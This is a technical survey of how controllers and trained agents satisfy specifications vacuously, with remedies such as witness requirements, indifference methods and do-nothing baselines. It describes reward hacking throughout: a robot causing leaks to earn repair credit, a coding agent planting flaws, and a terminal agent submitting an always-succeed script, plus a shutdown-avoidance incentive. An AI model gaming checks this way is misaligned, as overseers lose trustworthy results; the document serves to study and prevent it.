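| Hold | Hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fail | Hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fail | Fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the usual formula, a controller that breaks the assumptions and ignores its guarantees scores as high as one that meets its guarantees. The "don't be lazy" scores reward the controller for meeting the guarantees anyway, but breaking the assumptions still scores higher than trying to meet the guarantees and failing. Under the "cooperate" scores, breaking both the assumptions and the guarantees is the worst outcome.

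Copying the "cooperate" column to the leak rule would be a mistake. The designer wants an assumption to be true, such as a door opening now and then, so a controller that helps make it true usually does no harm. But nobody wants a leak, and the copied column would give the highest score to episodes where a leak occurs and gets repaired. F leak did the same, which made loosening the valve the best policy.

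### The arbiter that grants nothing

One of Bloem and colleagues' examples is an arbiter, a component that answers requests with grants:

(GF request ∧ G(request → X(¬request W grant))) → G(request → X grant)

The environment must keep making requests forever, but it may not repeat a request before it receives a grant. In return, the arbiter must grant each request at the next step. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because after the first request the environment must break an assumption, either by requesting again too early or by never requesting again.

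A stricter reading of the implication, standard for GR(1) (a restricted class of formulas for which synthesis is efficient), prevents this. The controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. An arbiter that withholds a grant loses under this reading, because it breaks "grant at the next step" one step after the request, before the environment has broken any safety assumption.

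The stricter reading doesn't help if the guarantee is G(request → F grant). No single step violates "eventually grant", so the arbiter can withhold grants forever without breaking a safety rule. The environment remains stuck and its assumptions fail, which excuses the arbiter from its guarantee. A deadline would close this loophole, because "grant within three steps" fails at an identifiable step.

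### Leaving the assumptions intact

D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, define three conditions that rule out such controllers more directly.

When a best-effort controller reaches a point where the assumptions can no longer hold, no other controller that meets the goals could have kept them possible from that point. This is the weakest condition, and it excuses a controller whose own earlier choices led there. In one of their examples, a controller can choose at the start between a branch where it works towards its goals and a branch where the assumptions will fail. No controller that meets the goals could do better from the second branch, so a controller that chooses it still counts as best-effort.

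An assumption-preserving controller must not prevent the environment from satisfying the assumptions if the environment could otherwise still have satisfied both them and the safety rules. This requirement rules out the bad branch. Every assumption-preserving controller is also best-effort, but some solvable specifications have no assumption-preserving controller.

The third condition, assumption compatibility, applies to the specification and the environment rather than to a finished controller. It requires that no controller can force the assumptions to fail from any state of the environment. The designer checks this by testing whether a controller whose only goal is to break the assumptions could succeed from any state. If none could, every controller that solves the original problem is both best-effort and assumption-preserving.

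D'Ippolito and colleagues report that checking every state doesn't raise the computational complexity of the problem. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the guide to the modelling tool MTSA, lists a command for the check. Compatibility is sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary, however, and it rejects any specification in which the environment needs the controller's help. In *Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2013) recommend compatibility as a guideline for writing assumptions.

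Their own factory example fails the check. A robot arm moves products between tools, and the specification assumes that raw products keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let each finished product return as a raw one. But a product can then return only after the robot finishes it, so a robot that does "absolutely nothing" makes the assumption fail and satisfies the specification. They suggest assuming instead that every finished product eventually returns as a raw one. The environment can meet this assumption whatever the robot does, so the robot can no longer satisfy the specification by staying idle.

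The designer needs to run the role-swapping check on the leak rule in both directions. The looser vacuity check already showed that the robot can guarantee that no leak registers. The robot can also loosen the valve to guarantee that one does, so the designer should not add F leak.

### How common the problem is, and what prevention costs

Later work calls a specification non-well-separated if a controller can avoid meeting its guarantees by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that this problem was common. Their tools also find a smallest set of assumptions that causes it, so the designer knows which ones to examine.

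Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students who wrote specifications for robots and traffic lights over a semester. Six two-person teams ran into non-well-separation. The synthesizer doesn't report this as an error, so many students noticed the problem only after watching the controller run for a while. One team's specification passed the tool's check that a controller exists, but the resulting controller met none of its guarantees. Another team assumed that an engine fault would be gone at the moment the robot reached its base, which would have required the environment to predict the robot's next move. The team fixed this by having the fault clear one step after the robot arrived.

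Designers can also change the synthesis algorithm instead of the specification. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) studies two robots in a small maze, each of which has to keep returning to two corners. The specification requires the controlled robot to keep visiting its corners only if the other robot keeps visiting its own. A standard tool produced a controlled robot that waits for the other robot to move away, then stays in one of that robot's corners forever.

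Their algorithm adds the condition that, at every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumptions. The other robot must always be able to reach its corner, even if it never does. Whether it could reach the corner depends on runs that didn't happen, so no formula about single traces can express the condition. A reward computed from one episode at a time can't express it either, for the same reason it can't require a witness.

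The extra condition leaves the worst-case complexity of the symbolic algorithm unchanged, but it made synthesis about ten times slower in mazes where blocking was possible:

| Maze with 20 goals per robot | Standard algorithm | Environment-friendly algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking possible | 21 s, 64 states | 201 s, 5,799 states |
| Blocking impossible | 37 s, 3,926 states | 163 s, 6,000 states |

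The standard controller is tiny in the first row because it blocks the other robot, which takes little planning. When the other robot could jump over the controlled one, blocking was impossible, and the standard algorithm also needed thousands of states.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the condition. It assumes that the environment can use any opening the controller leaves. If the other robot had to recharge in one corner before going to the next, the controlled robot might leave open only a route that the other can't take.

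In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) similarly build controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, and add quick tests for non-well-separation. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2016) gives an algorithm for finding optimal assumptions that the environment can ensure.

### Measuring control over a trigger

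In reinforcement learning the environment is random rather than adversarial, so the designer can ask how much the agent's policy changes the trigger's probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its probability is the same under every policy.

A registered leak is highly riggable. Its probability is 0 if the robot waits, 0.3 if it inspects and 1 if it loosens the valve. The designer can narrow this range from either end. Banning the robot from loosening the valve lowers the maximum to 0.3. Requiring an inspection raises the minimum to 0.3 for any policy that meets the requirement. Injecting leaks during training also raises the minimum, because some leaks then occur whatever the robot does. Indifference methods leave the range unchanged but stop it from affecting the reward.

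### Banning known ways of causing the trigger

Suppose the designer keeps F leak and adds G ¬loosen, which forbids the robot from loosening the valve. Loosening it then scores 0 and inspecting scores 0.27, so the robot inspects.

This works only if the valve is the only way to cause a leak. Suppose the robot can also crack a joint by driving into it, and 60% of those repairs succeed. If it inspects first and cracks a joint whenever the pipes are sound, it scores 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. The designer can ban that too, but a third method that works only 10% of the time would still raise the score from 0.27 to 0.34. Each ban makes causing a leak less rewarding, but the incentive remains until the designer finds every method.

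Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, show how easy it is to miss a way for the agent to break the designer's assumptions. In their example, a robot has to patrol through a door. The designer assumes that the door keeps opening, and also that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but the robot can make them conflict by standing just inside the closed door forever. The designer could add an exception for that spot, but Ehlers and colleagues warn that such cases "can be numerous and hard to find". In another example, the robot corners a moving obstacle instead of going to its own goal, so the obstacle can't move away as the designer assumed it would.

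The coding agent that planted security flaws shows the same limit in practice. About half of its false reports remained after the researchers blocked one family of tricks.

Bans can also block legitimate work. If the robot has to loosen a valve to drain a pipe before repairing it, G ¬loosen rules out the repair. The designer could instead ban only loosening that causes a leak, but this requires a label for whether the robot caused the leak.

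### Requiring the opportunity instead of the event

The designer can avoid rewarding leaks at all by requiring the robot to put itself in a position where it would find one. The supermarket robot's patrol requirement works this way. For the maintenance robot, the opportunity is an inspection:

F inspect ∧ G(leak → F fix)

| Policy | With F leak | With F inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.27 | 0.97 |
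| Inspect, and loosen the valve if there is no leak | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loosen the valve, then repair it | 0.90 | 0 |

Both versions stop the robot from waiting. With F leak, an inspecting robot gains 0.63 by loosening the valve when it finds nothing. With F inspect, it loses 0.07 by doing the same, because a leak no longer earns anything and every repair might fail. The designer doesn't need to list the ways of causing a leak, since none of them benefits the robot.

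But the robot still does better if it finds fewer leaks, so it has a reason to inspect badly. If an inspection detects a share d of hidden leaks, the satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.3 × d × 0.1, or 1 − 0.03d. That probability is 0.97 for a thorough inspection, 0.99 for one that catches a third of the leaks, and 1 for a glance that catches none. If a glance is enough to make the label inspect true, the best policy is to glance at the pipe and leave.

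The designer could make the label inspect true only after the robot has held a pressure gauge on the pipe long enough to get a reading. That would make it harder to satisfy the requirement without learning whether there is a leak, although the robot could still pick the pipe least likely to have one.

### Injecting triggers during training

During training, the designer can create leaks at random instead of waiting for them to occur or letting the robot cause them. Suppose the training program causes a leak in half of all episodes and registers it immediately, and the original rule G(leak → F fix) applies. A robot that ignores the leaks scores 0.5, while one that repairs them scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Loosening the valve in the other episodes would only add a risk of failure.

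The incentive to repair leaks depends on how often they are injected. If a share i of the episodes has a leak, repairing scores 0.9i more than ignoring. At 5% of episodes, repairing scores 0.995 and ignoring scores 0.95, so the training signal is much weaker. Whether a leak occurs must also be independent of the robot's behaviour. If leaks appeared only when the robot was near a pipe, it could avoid them by staying away from the pipes.

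Injecting registered leaks teaches the robot to repair leaks but not to search for them. In the half of the episodes without an injected leak, waiting still scores 1 and inspecting scores 0.97. A robot that also inspects in those episodes averages 0.935 across all episodes, while one that waits for an alarm averages 0.95.

The training program can reward searching by hiding the leak from the robot and using its own records to set the label to true. If the injected leak is the only one in its episode, waiting for an alarm now scores 0.5, while inspecting every time scores 0.935. The designer also has to hide the automaton's state until the robot finds the leak, because the state "repair owed" would reveal that there was one.

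| Policy | Robot is told of the injected leak | Injected leak is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Never inspect or repair | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair when told, never inspect | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Repair when told, otherwise inspect | 0.935 | 0.935 |

Any other clue causes the same problem. If injected leaks make a distinctive noise, the robot can inspect only when it hears the noise, which scores 0.95, higher than always inspecting. After training, when nobody injects leaks, this robot never inspects and leaves a hidden leak running in 30% of episodes, like the robot that waits.

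Unrepresentative leaks can act as a clue too. If the training program always puts the leak in the same easily reached joint, the robot can check only that joint. It will also score 0.95, and a designer who looks only at the score might think it had learned to inspect pipes.

Engineers already create rare events when they test controllers. In Ma'ayan and Maoz's class, one team complained that some problems "only occurred once in many runs", which made a faulty controller look correct. Another team changed the simulation's random choices so that rare events happened more often, and two wrote specific scenarios. These controllers were finished before testing began, so they couldn't adapt to the tests. A policy trained on injected events can adapt to them, so the designer should also test it on triggers from a source not used in training.

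### Removing the incentive to influence the trigger

Indifference methods change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by making the trigger more or less likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain them with a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, or asks for identification. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving anyone else. It also loses 1 whenever it asks for identification, and 1 if a human catches a mistake it made at the door. Humans check only 1% of people.

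The wristband is a trigger that the robot itself creates. By these numbers, giving a wristband to someone who looks underage is worth about 0.99 to the robot and refusing is worth 0, so the best policy is to give everyone a wristband and then sell them drinks.

In what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a policy counterfactual, the reward depends on what would have happened if the robot had followed a fixed default policy, which here is to check everyone's identification. The robot earns 1 for serving someone who would have received a wristband under that policy, meaning someone old enough. Handing out extra wristbands no longer changes the reward for serving a drink. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot's best policy is then to give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

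For the maintenance robot, a suitable default would be "inspect the pipes and never touch the valve". If this policy would have found a leak, the robot has to repair that leak to earn the reward. Otherwise, the robot passes.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 |
| Inspect, then repair any leak | 0.97 |
| Loosen the valve, then repair it | 0.70 |
| Inspect, and loosen the valve if there is no leak | 0.97 |

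The robot no longer gains reward by waiting or by loosening the valve. But valve leaks don't affect the reward, so a robot that loosens the valve after finding nothing scores the same as one that leaves it alone. Any small penalty for touching the valve breaks this tie, whereas with F leak the penalty had to exceed 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the default. If the default were to wait, no leak would ever register under it, and every policy would score 1. The designer also needs to know or estimate what would have happened under the default. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real building it requires knowing about leaks that nobody has found, and a designer who knew about them could have used a label for physical leaks instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent has a correct model of its world.

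Path-specific objectives apply similar reasoning to a diagram of causes and effects. The robot's actions affect its reward by changing whether a leak registers and whether the leak gets repaired. The designer fixes whether the leak registers at its value under a default policy, and rewards the robot only for its effect on repairs. This also requires a default policy and a model that can replay an episode with the trigger changed.

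Armstrong and O'Rourke's other method, the causal counterfactual, doesn't need a default policy. In the concert example, drinks count towards the reward only for people whom a human has checked at random. The robot can't influence who gets checked, so its best policy is again to serve only people it believes are adults. But only one person in a hundred provides any reward for drinks, which could slow learning.

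A random check plays much the same role here as an injected leak. If the maintenance robot earned a reward only for each repair of a leak that the training program had injected, it would gain nothing by loosening the valve over and over.

Designers can also compensate the agent for the trigger. When a leak registers, the robot's chance of passing drops from 1 to 0.9, so the designer could add 0.1 to its score at that moment. Waiting, inspecting and loosening the valve would then all score 1. But the compensation has to be accurate. If valve repairs actually succeed 99% of the time, loosening the valve scores 1.09 and the robot goes back to causing leaks. Even with accurate compensation, the robot has no reason to inspect unless the designer adds one, such as F inspect.

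The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an AI system with a shutdown button. In a naive version of the method, the system receives as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to earn from the point where it reaches the button. It then has no reason to resist at that point, but may still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button. In the paper's example, the system allows itself to be shut down because avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the system would expect to earn if it avoided shutdown altogether. Similarly, compensation that makes the maintenance robot indifferent to a leak once it has reached the pipe won't make it go there if the trip reduces its reward.

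## Can an agent be required to show that a clause was exercised?

A formula about single traces can't require a system to contain a witness, but a program that builds controllers can check the whole system and reject it if it has none. *Vacuity in synthesis* (Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a method for reactive synthesis. The paper's tool looks for a system that satisfies the formula on every trace and has at least one witness for each strengthened version of the formula.

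### An arbiter with two clients

Their main example is an arbiter that serves two clients but never both at once:

G(request1 → F grant1) ∧ G(request2 → F grant2) ∧ G ¬(grant1 ∧ grant2)

The smallest system that satisfies this formula has two states and alternates between the two grants forever. It ignores the requests, so it passes vacuously. A witness for request1 is a trace on which client 1 eventually stops receiving grants. A correct arbiter can stop granting to client 1 only if client 1 has stopped sending requests, so such a trace shows that requests affect the grants.

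When the tool requires a witness for each client, it produces an arbiter that can keep serving either client for as long as necessary. On one trace, only client 2 ever receives grants, and on another, only client 1 does after the first step. The arbiter is still wasteful because it keeps giving client 2 grants even if neither client ever requests one.

The grants also need witnesses. Any trace with a request from client 1 is a witness for grant1, and every arbiter has such traces because the clients control the requests.

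For the leak rule, G(leak → F fix), the reverse is true. A robot that waits never repairs anything, so its traces already show that it isn't satisfying the rule by making repairs regardless of leaks. Only requiring the witness for fix, a trace on which a leak registers, could change its behaviour. An arbiter gets such a trace from its clients, but the robot has to produce one itself, either by inspecting for leaks or by loosening the valve to cause one.

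### How the solver's task changes

The tool extends bounded synthesis, in which the user fixes the number of states and a constraint solver fills in the transitions and outputs.

Ordinary bounded synthesis uses an automaton that detects violations to make sure every trace satisfies the formula. A trace violates the formula if it can take this automaton through an alarm state infinitely often. The solver must assign a number to each reachable combination of system state and automaton state. The number may never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise after every alarm state. No such numbering exists if a loop passes through an alarm state, because the number would have to rise along the loop and still return to its starting value. So if the solver finds a numbering, no trace violates the formula.

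The solver needs only one suitable path to find a witness. The tool builds an automaton that recognises witnesses, and the solver marks a path through the combined states. It must mark the starting state and at least one successor of every marked state. The number must fall at every step along this path until the automaton reaches an accepting state, after which the number can take any value again. A whole number that can't go below zero can't fall forever, so the path must keep returning to accepting states, which makes it a witness.

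The tool solves both kinds of constraint together, with a separate numbering for the formula and for each witness. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues note that this doesn't change the asymptotic complexity but usually takes longer. They tested 164 benchmark specifications with a one-hour time limit. Ordinary bounded synthesis found a system for 85 of them, and the non-vacuous version ran out of time on three of those.

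### Recovering deleted requirements

Because nobody can directly measure whether a system matches its designer's intent, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues tested whether their method could fill in missing parts of a specification. They took three complete arbiter specifications, deleted some clauses, and asked the tool for less and less vacuous systems that satisfied the rest.

| Arbiter | Behaviour that the full specification requires | Rounds needed |
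|---|---|---|
| "Next" | A grant at the next step if and only if the client requests one | 3 |
| "Full" | An eventual grant for every request, and no unnecessary grants | 4 |
| "Pnueli" | A grant in answer to each request, which stays on as long as the request does | 1 |

In all three cases, the tool produced a system that satisfied the full specification, including clauses it had not been given. The researchers stress that the method doesn't guarantee this in general.

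The experiment also suited the method, because in at least two of the three cases the deletions allowed the arbiter to issue unnecessary grants. The "full" arbiter lost the clauses that prohibited them, and the shortened "Pnueli" specification let the arbiter turn a grant on and never turn it off. Requiring traces on which grants stop directly counters both problems. A missing deadline would probably be harder to recover, because requiring a trace on which grants eventually stop does not limit how long they can take to start.

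### Why there may be no least vacuous system

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues consider one system less vacuous than another if it produces a witness on every input sequence where the other does, and on at least one more. They make this comparison separately for each type of witness. The tool can start with any system and repeatedly search for a less vacuous one until none exists within the limit on the number of states.

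With a limit of four states, the search for a two-client arbiter ends with a system that stops serving each client once that client stops sending requests, and no correct arbiter of any size is less vacuous.

Other specifications have no such end point. Suppose an arbiter must eventually issue a grant if a request stays on forever, but not if the client drops it. A witness is then a trace with no grants. The arbiter gets no advance signal of whether the client will drop the request, so it has to wait for some number of steps and then issue a grant. If it waits 10 steps, it produces a witness whenever the client drops the request within 10 steps. Each additional step of waiting adds another witness, so every correct system is more vacuous than one that waits longer, but a system that waits forever violates the specification.

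In this case the ordering favors delay, so a designer who asked for the least vacuous system of a given size would get an arbiter that waits as long as its memory allows.

A specification can also have several best systems that can't be ranked against each other. In one example, an arbiter has to issue at least one grant at the second step. If there was no request, withholding grant 1 would produce a witness for one clause and withholding grant 2 would produce a witness for another, but the arbiter can't withhold both. It always responds the same way to the same inputs, so it has to choose which one to withhold. A stochastic policy can avoid this choice by withholding each grant half the time.

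### Obliging games

Requiring one witness is weak, because a system can satisfy the requirement with a single trace that exercises the clause and then never exercise it again. Obliging games, introduced in 2010, require the system to achieve a strong objective on every run while keeping a weak objective, such as exercising the clause, possible throughout.

In *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, Hausmann and Piterman (2024) call a strategy graciously winning if it guarantees the strong objective and, after any finite beginning, leaves some continuation in which the system still follows the strategy and the run achieves the weak objective too. The environment decides whether to take that continuation.

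In one example, the strong objective is that all grants recur forever if all requests do. A system can satisfy this objective by permanently blocking one request. Making "all requests recur forever" the weak objective rules that out. The environmentally-friendly algorithm for robots in a maze solves a game of this type.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) goes further and defines a hierarchy of cooperation levels between a system and its environment. Its procedure always builds a controller at the highest level currently possible, and it takes at most doubly exponential time, the same bound as standard synthesis.

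*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) describes how to convert obliging games into ordinary games, which roughly multiplies the number of game states by the number of automaton states needed for the weak objective. In Hausmann and Piterman's version, the system's player commits to a complete continuation. The environment's player can follow it to check that it achieves both objectives, or leave it at any point and demand a new one. The memory needed for a gracious strategy then grows only linearly with the size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were generally exponential.

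The approach works poorly on the leak example. If the strong objective is the leak rule and the weak objective is F leak, no gracious strategy exists. Any registered leak might end in a failed repair, so a robot that must satisfy the rule on every run can never let a leak register.

If repairs never failed, a gracious strategy would exist, but it would be harmful. The weak objective has to remain possible even in an episode that starts with sound pipes. In that episode a leak can only come from the valve, so every gracious strategy loosens it. An arbiter doesn't have this problem because its clients can always send another request.

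### A minimum witness probability

A policy trained in a random environment can be held to a rate instead. The designer chooses a threshold δ and looks for the policy that solves:

maximise P(the trace satisfies the specification)
subject to P(the trace is a witness) ≥ δ

Researchers have published methods for problems of this form, but none appears to have used these methods to make a learned policy exercise a clause. Applying them to vacuity is therefore a proposal, and the leak figures below are calculations rather than experimental results.

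The closest published calculation is Bacchiani's environmental floor, which sets a minimum on satisfaction instead and is used to audit agents after training. Bacchiani also suggests retraining towards a policy that exercises the clause, and adding the constraint would be one way to do that. In FrozenLake, the route across the square labelled "act" would satisfy the constraint even at δ = 1, with no loss in the objective.

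For the leak rule, a three-state automaton can classify each trace. A trace that ends in "no leak so far" passes vacuously, one that ends in "repair owed" fails, and one that ends in "everything repaired" is a witness. Each policy's witness probability is therefore its score with F leak added: 0 for waiting, 0.27 for inspecting and 0.90 for loosening the valve. Adding F leak makes the robot maximise this probability, while the constraint only sets a minimum for it.

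### Finding the policy

If the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities, linear programming can solve the problem. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that takes several temporal formulas, each with a minimum probability, and decides whether any policy can meet all the minimums. The algorithm constructs such a policy if one exists, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment. It can handle witnesses directly, because the condition "satisfies the original formula but not the strengthened one" is itself a temporal formula.

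The resulting policy may need memory and random choices. In one of their examples, an agent has three actions. The first reaches target A with probability 0.6 and never reaches B, the second reaches B with probability 0.8 and never reaches A, and the third reaches each with probability 0.5. If the agent must reach A with probability at least 0.55, it maximizes its chance of reaching B by tossing a fair coin between the first and third actions, which gives 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B.

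A specification with several clauses needs a minimum for each one, and its automaton has to remember which clauses the trace has exercised. With ten independent rules like the leak rule, the automaton would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) explain in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* that checking several minimums takes polynomial time if reaching any target ends the run. If the agent must visit several ordinary targets with probability 1, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because a strategy has to remember which targets it has already seen. They list PRISM, Storm and MultiGain among the tools that compute trade-offs between such objectives.

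A stricter version requires the agent to satisfy the specification on every run, including runs with probability zero, and to produce witnesses with probability at least δ. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) show in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether a strategy can meet both requirements is in NP ∩ coNP, the same class as for a single parity objective against an adversary.

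But the strategy may need unlimited memory. In the paper's example, the agent works in rounds and tries to reach a certain state in each one. If it fails, it uses a fallback that protects the guaranteed objective but counts against the other one. The agent makes round i long enough that its chance of failure is below 2⁻ⁱ. These chances add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 the agent uses the fallback only finitely often. But the rounds must keep getting longer, so no fixed amount of memory is enough to count their steps. For the leak robot, this version has no solution with δ above zero, since any repair might fail.

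If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from samples. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often while keeping the probability for another set above a threshold. For example, a robot might have to keep servicing several locations while also ensuring, with at least a minimum probability, that it keeps returning to its charger.

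Fixed-length episodes fit a simpler case that the paper also solves, in which the run stays in a target state once it reaches one. The best policy is then a mixture of two deterministic policies, and the agent picks one at random before the run starts. The number of samples needed for each state-action pair grows roughly as B/ε², where B is an upper bound on the average time before the run settles and ε is the permitted error. For 20-step episodes and an error of 0.01, B/ε² is 200,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also needs a simulator that it can start from any state, and the policy it returns may miss the threshold by up to ε.

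In larger environments, a designer might simply add a bonus of λ for each witness to the reward of 1 for each pass. No fixed bonus works for the leak robot. If a leak registers in a share x of episodes, the average reward is

1 − 0.1x + 0.9λx

The robot does best by waiting when λ is below 1/9, and by making a leak register in every episode when λ is above 1/9. Training therefore has to adjust the bonus between batches, raising it when witnesses are too rare and lowering it when they are more common than necessary. The final policy can then be a mixture of policies from different stages.

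The designer can estimate the witness probability by counting witnesses. Being 95% confident that the probability is at least 0.2 requires about 221 witnesses in 1,000 episodes. Rare triggers require far more data. If only one episode in 1,000 had a hidden leak, a robot that always inspected would produce about nine witnesses in 10,000 episodes.

### Manufactured witnesses

The constraint stops the robot from always waiting, but it doesn't make the robot look for hidden leaks. The robot can mix waiting with inspecting or with loosening the valve, and both mixtures give the same satisfaction probability:

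| Threshold δ | Episodes with an inspection | Or: episodes with a loosened valve | Satisfaction probability of either | Average leaks left if it inspects | Average leaks left if it loosens the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 37% | 11% | 0.989 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 22% | 0.978 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.27 | 100% | 30% | 0.970 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The scores are equal because the robot repairs 90% of registered leaks, whatever their cause. If it could repair 99% of valve leaks, loosening the valve would score about 0.998 at δ = 0.2, compared with 0.978 for inspecting, so the robot would loosen the valve to create leaks that serve as witnesses.

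The constraint limits how often the agent loosens the valve. When the specification included F leak, every optimal policy loosened it whenever the pipes were sound. Under the constraint with δ = 0.2, an optimal policy loosens it in at most 22% of episodes, because each additional leak lowers the satisfaction probability.

Requiring the robot to follow the same plan in every episode would break the tie. Always inspecting would then meet δ = 0.2 with a score of 0.97, while always loosening the valve would score 0.90. The requirement wouldn't help if valve leaks were easier to repair, since always loosening the valve would then score 0.99. The robot might also replace the coin toss with another source of randomness, such as a noisy sensor reading.

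The threshold also has to match how often leaks occur. An honest robot can't produce witnesses with a probability above 0.27, so a robot can meet a higher threshold only by loosening the valve. If the building gets better pipes and only 10% of episodes start with a hidden leak, the honest maximum falls to 0.09. If the designer leaves δ at 0.2, the robot must then cause and repair a leak in at least 11 of every 100 episodes.

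Injected leaks would make the threshold easier to set. Suppose the training program hides a leak in half of the episodes and counts only repairs of those leaks as witnesses. Loosening the valve then doesn't count towards the threshold. Because the designer chooses how often the leaks occur, the honest maximum depends only on how often repairs succeed. Here it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With δ = 0.4, the robot has to inspect in at least 89% of episodes if it can't tell which ones contain an injected leak. If it can tell, it needs to inspect in only 44%.

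## How are vacuous passes blocked when language models are trained on tests and proofs?

Developers who train language models to write software often use a pass-or-fail reward like the maintenance robot's. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), for example, a model working at a command line earns 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise. Other developers use a proof checker, which accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets a formal specification. A program can pass either kind of check vacuously.

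### Three empty passes

Suppose a shop's function price(amount, member) charges everyone the full amount, and the task is to give members 10% off. The designer supplies one test:

price(100, member = false) = 100

This test passes before the model has changed anything, because it never involves a member.

For proofs, take Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each Dafny method has a contract made up of preconditions ("requires") and postconditions ("ensures"). The verifier tries to prove that if the input meets the preconditions, the output meets the postconditions. Any program satisfies that "if … then" statement when no input can meet the precondition:

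```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires a > b && b > a
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{ m := 0; }
```

Two numbers can't each be larger than the other, so the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0. It also accepts that program if the postcondition is empty:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures true
{ m := 0; }
```

In the terms used for the leak rule, the first contract has a trigger that never occurs, and the second counts any output as a response.

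### A do-nothing agent should score zero

A designer can look for vacuous passes by running an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on τ-bench, where a language model handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. The do-nothing agent scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

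The do-nothing agent passed tasks that the benchmark's designers had deliberately made impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, which an idle agent also leaves. The benchmark is still in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the same rule, under which an agent succeeds if and only if the database matches the expected outcome.

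This also makes higher scores hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 (54%), and GPT-5 at medium effort passed 15 (30%). If 19 of the 50 tasks were impossible, as the 38% figure implies, then Claude Opus 4.1 may have completed as few as 8 of the 31 tasks that needed a change, and GPT-5 must have failed at least four tasks that an idle agent passes.

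Deleting the impossible tasks would reduce the do-nothing score to zero, but the agent would no longer be rewarded for refusing correctly. A designer could instead require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why the ticket can't be changed. The agent might then learn to look up every ticket and refuse every request, so the task set also needs similar requests that the airline's rules allow.

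The do-nothing run takes very little effort, but benchmark designers often leave it out. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that at least seven, including SWE-bench Verified and WebArena, reported no results for trivial agents. On WebArena, where agents use websites, an idle agent passes about 4% of tasks. The run is also useful for checking training tasks. In *Endless Terminals*, the model o3 succeeded in all 16 attempts on about half of the tasks. Those tasks may be easy, or some of their tests may pass whatever the model does, and a do-nothing run would distinguish these cases.

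### Tests that fail before the change

A designer can apply the same idea to individual tests by running each one on the old code. If a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the change affected the result, much as a witness shows that a clause mattered. In the shop example, price(100, member = true) = 90 is such a test.

SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, includes an issue only if the human fix turns at least one test from failing to passing. It also runs tests that passed before the fix and must still pass. Both kinds are needed. For example, if a shop's software is supposed to start giving members a discount, a model could pass a test of the members' price by giving everyone the discount, unless another test checks that non-members still pay full price.

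These tests reject the unchanged code but not every wrong change. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix, even though people had vetted the tests in that version. Correcting for this changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that would probably pass both earlier checks. The agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers, and the grader compared the replacement's answers with the original's. But the original was defective and reported success for every comparison, even false ones. The agent tried a few contradictory inputs, concluded that the program always returned success, and submitted a script that did the same, which received full reward. There was no replacement to run before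 the agent started, so the test would have failed at first and passed afterwards, and an agent that did nothing would have scored zero.

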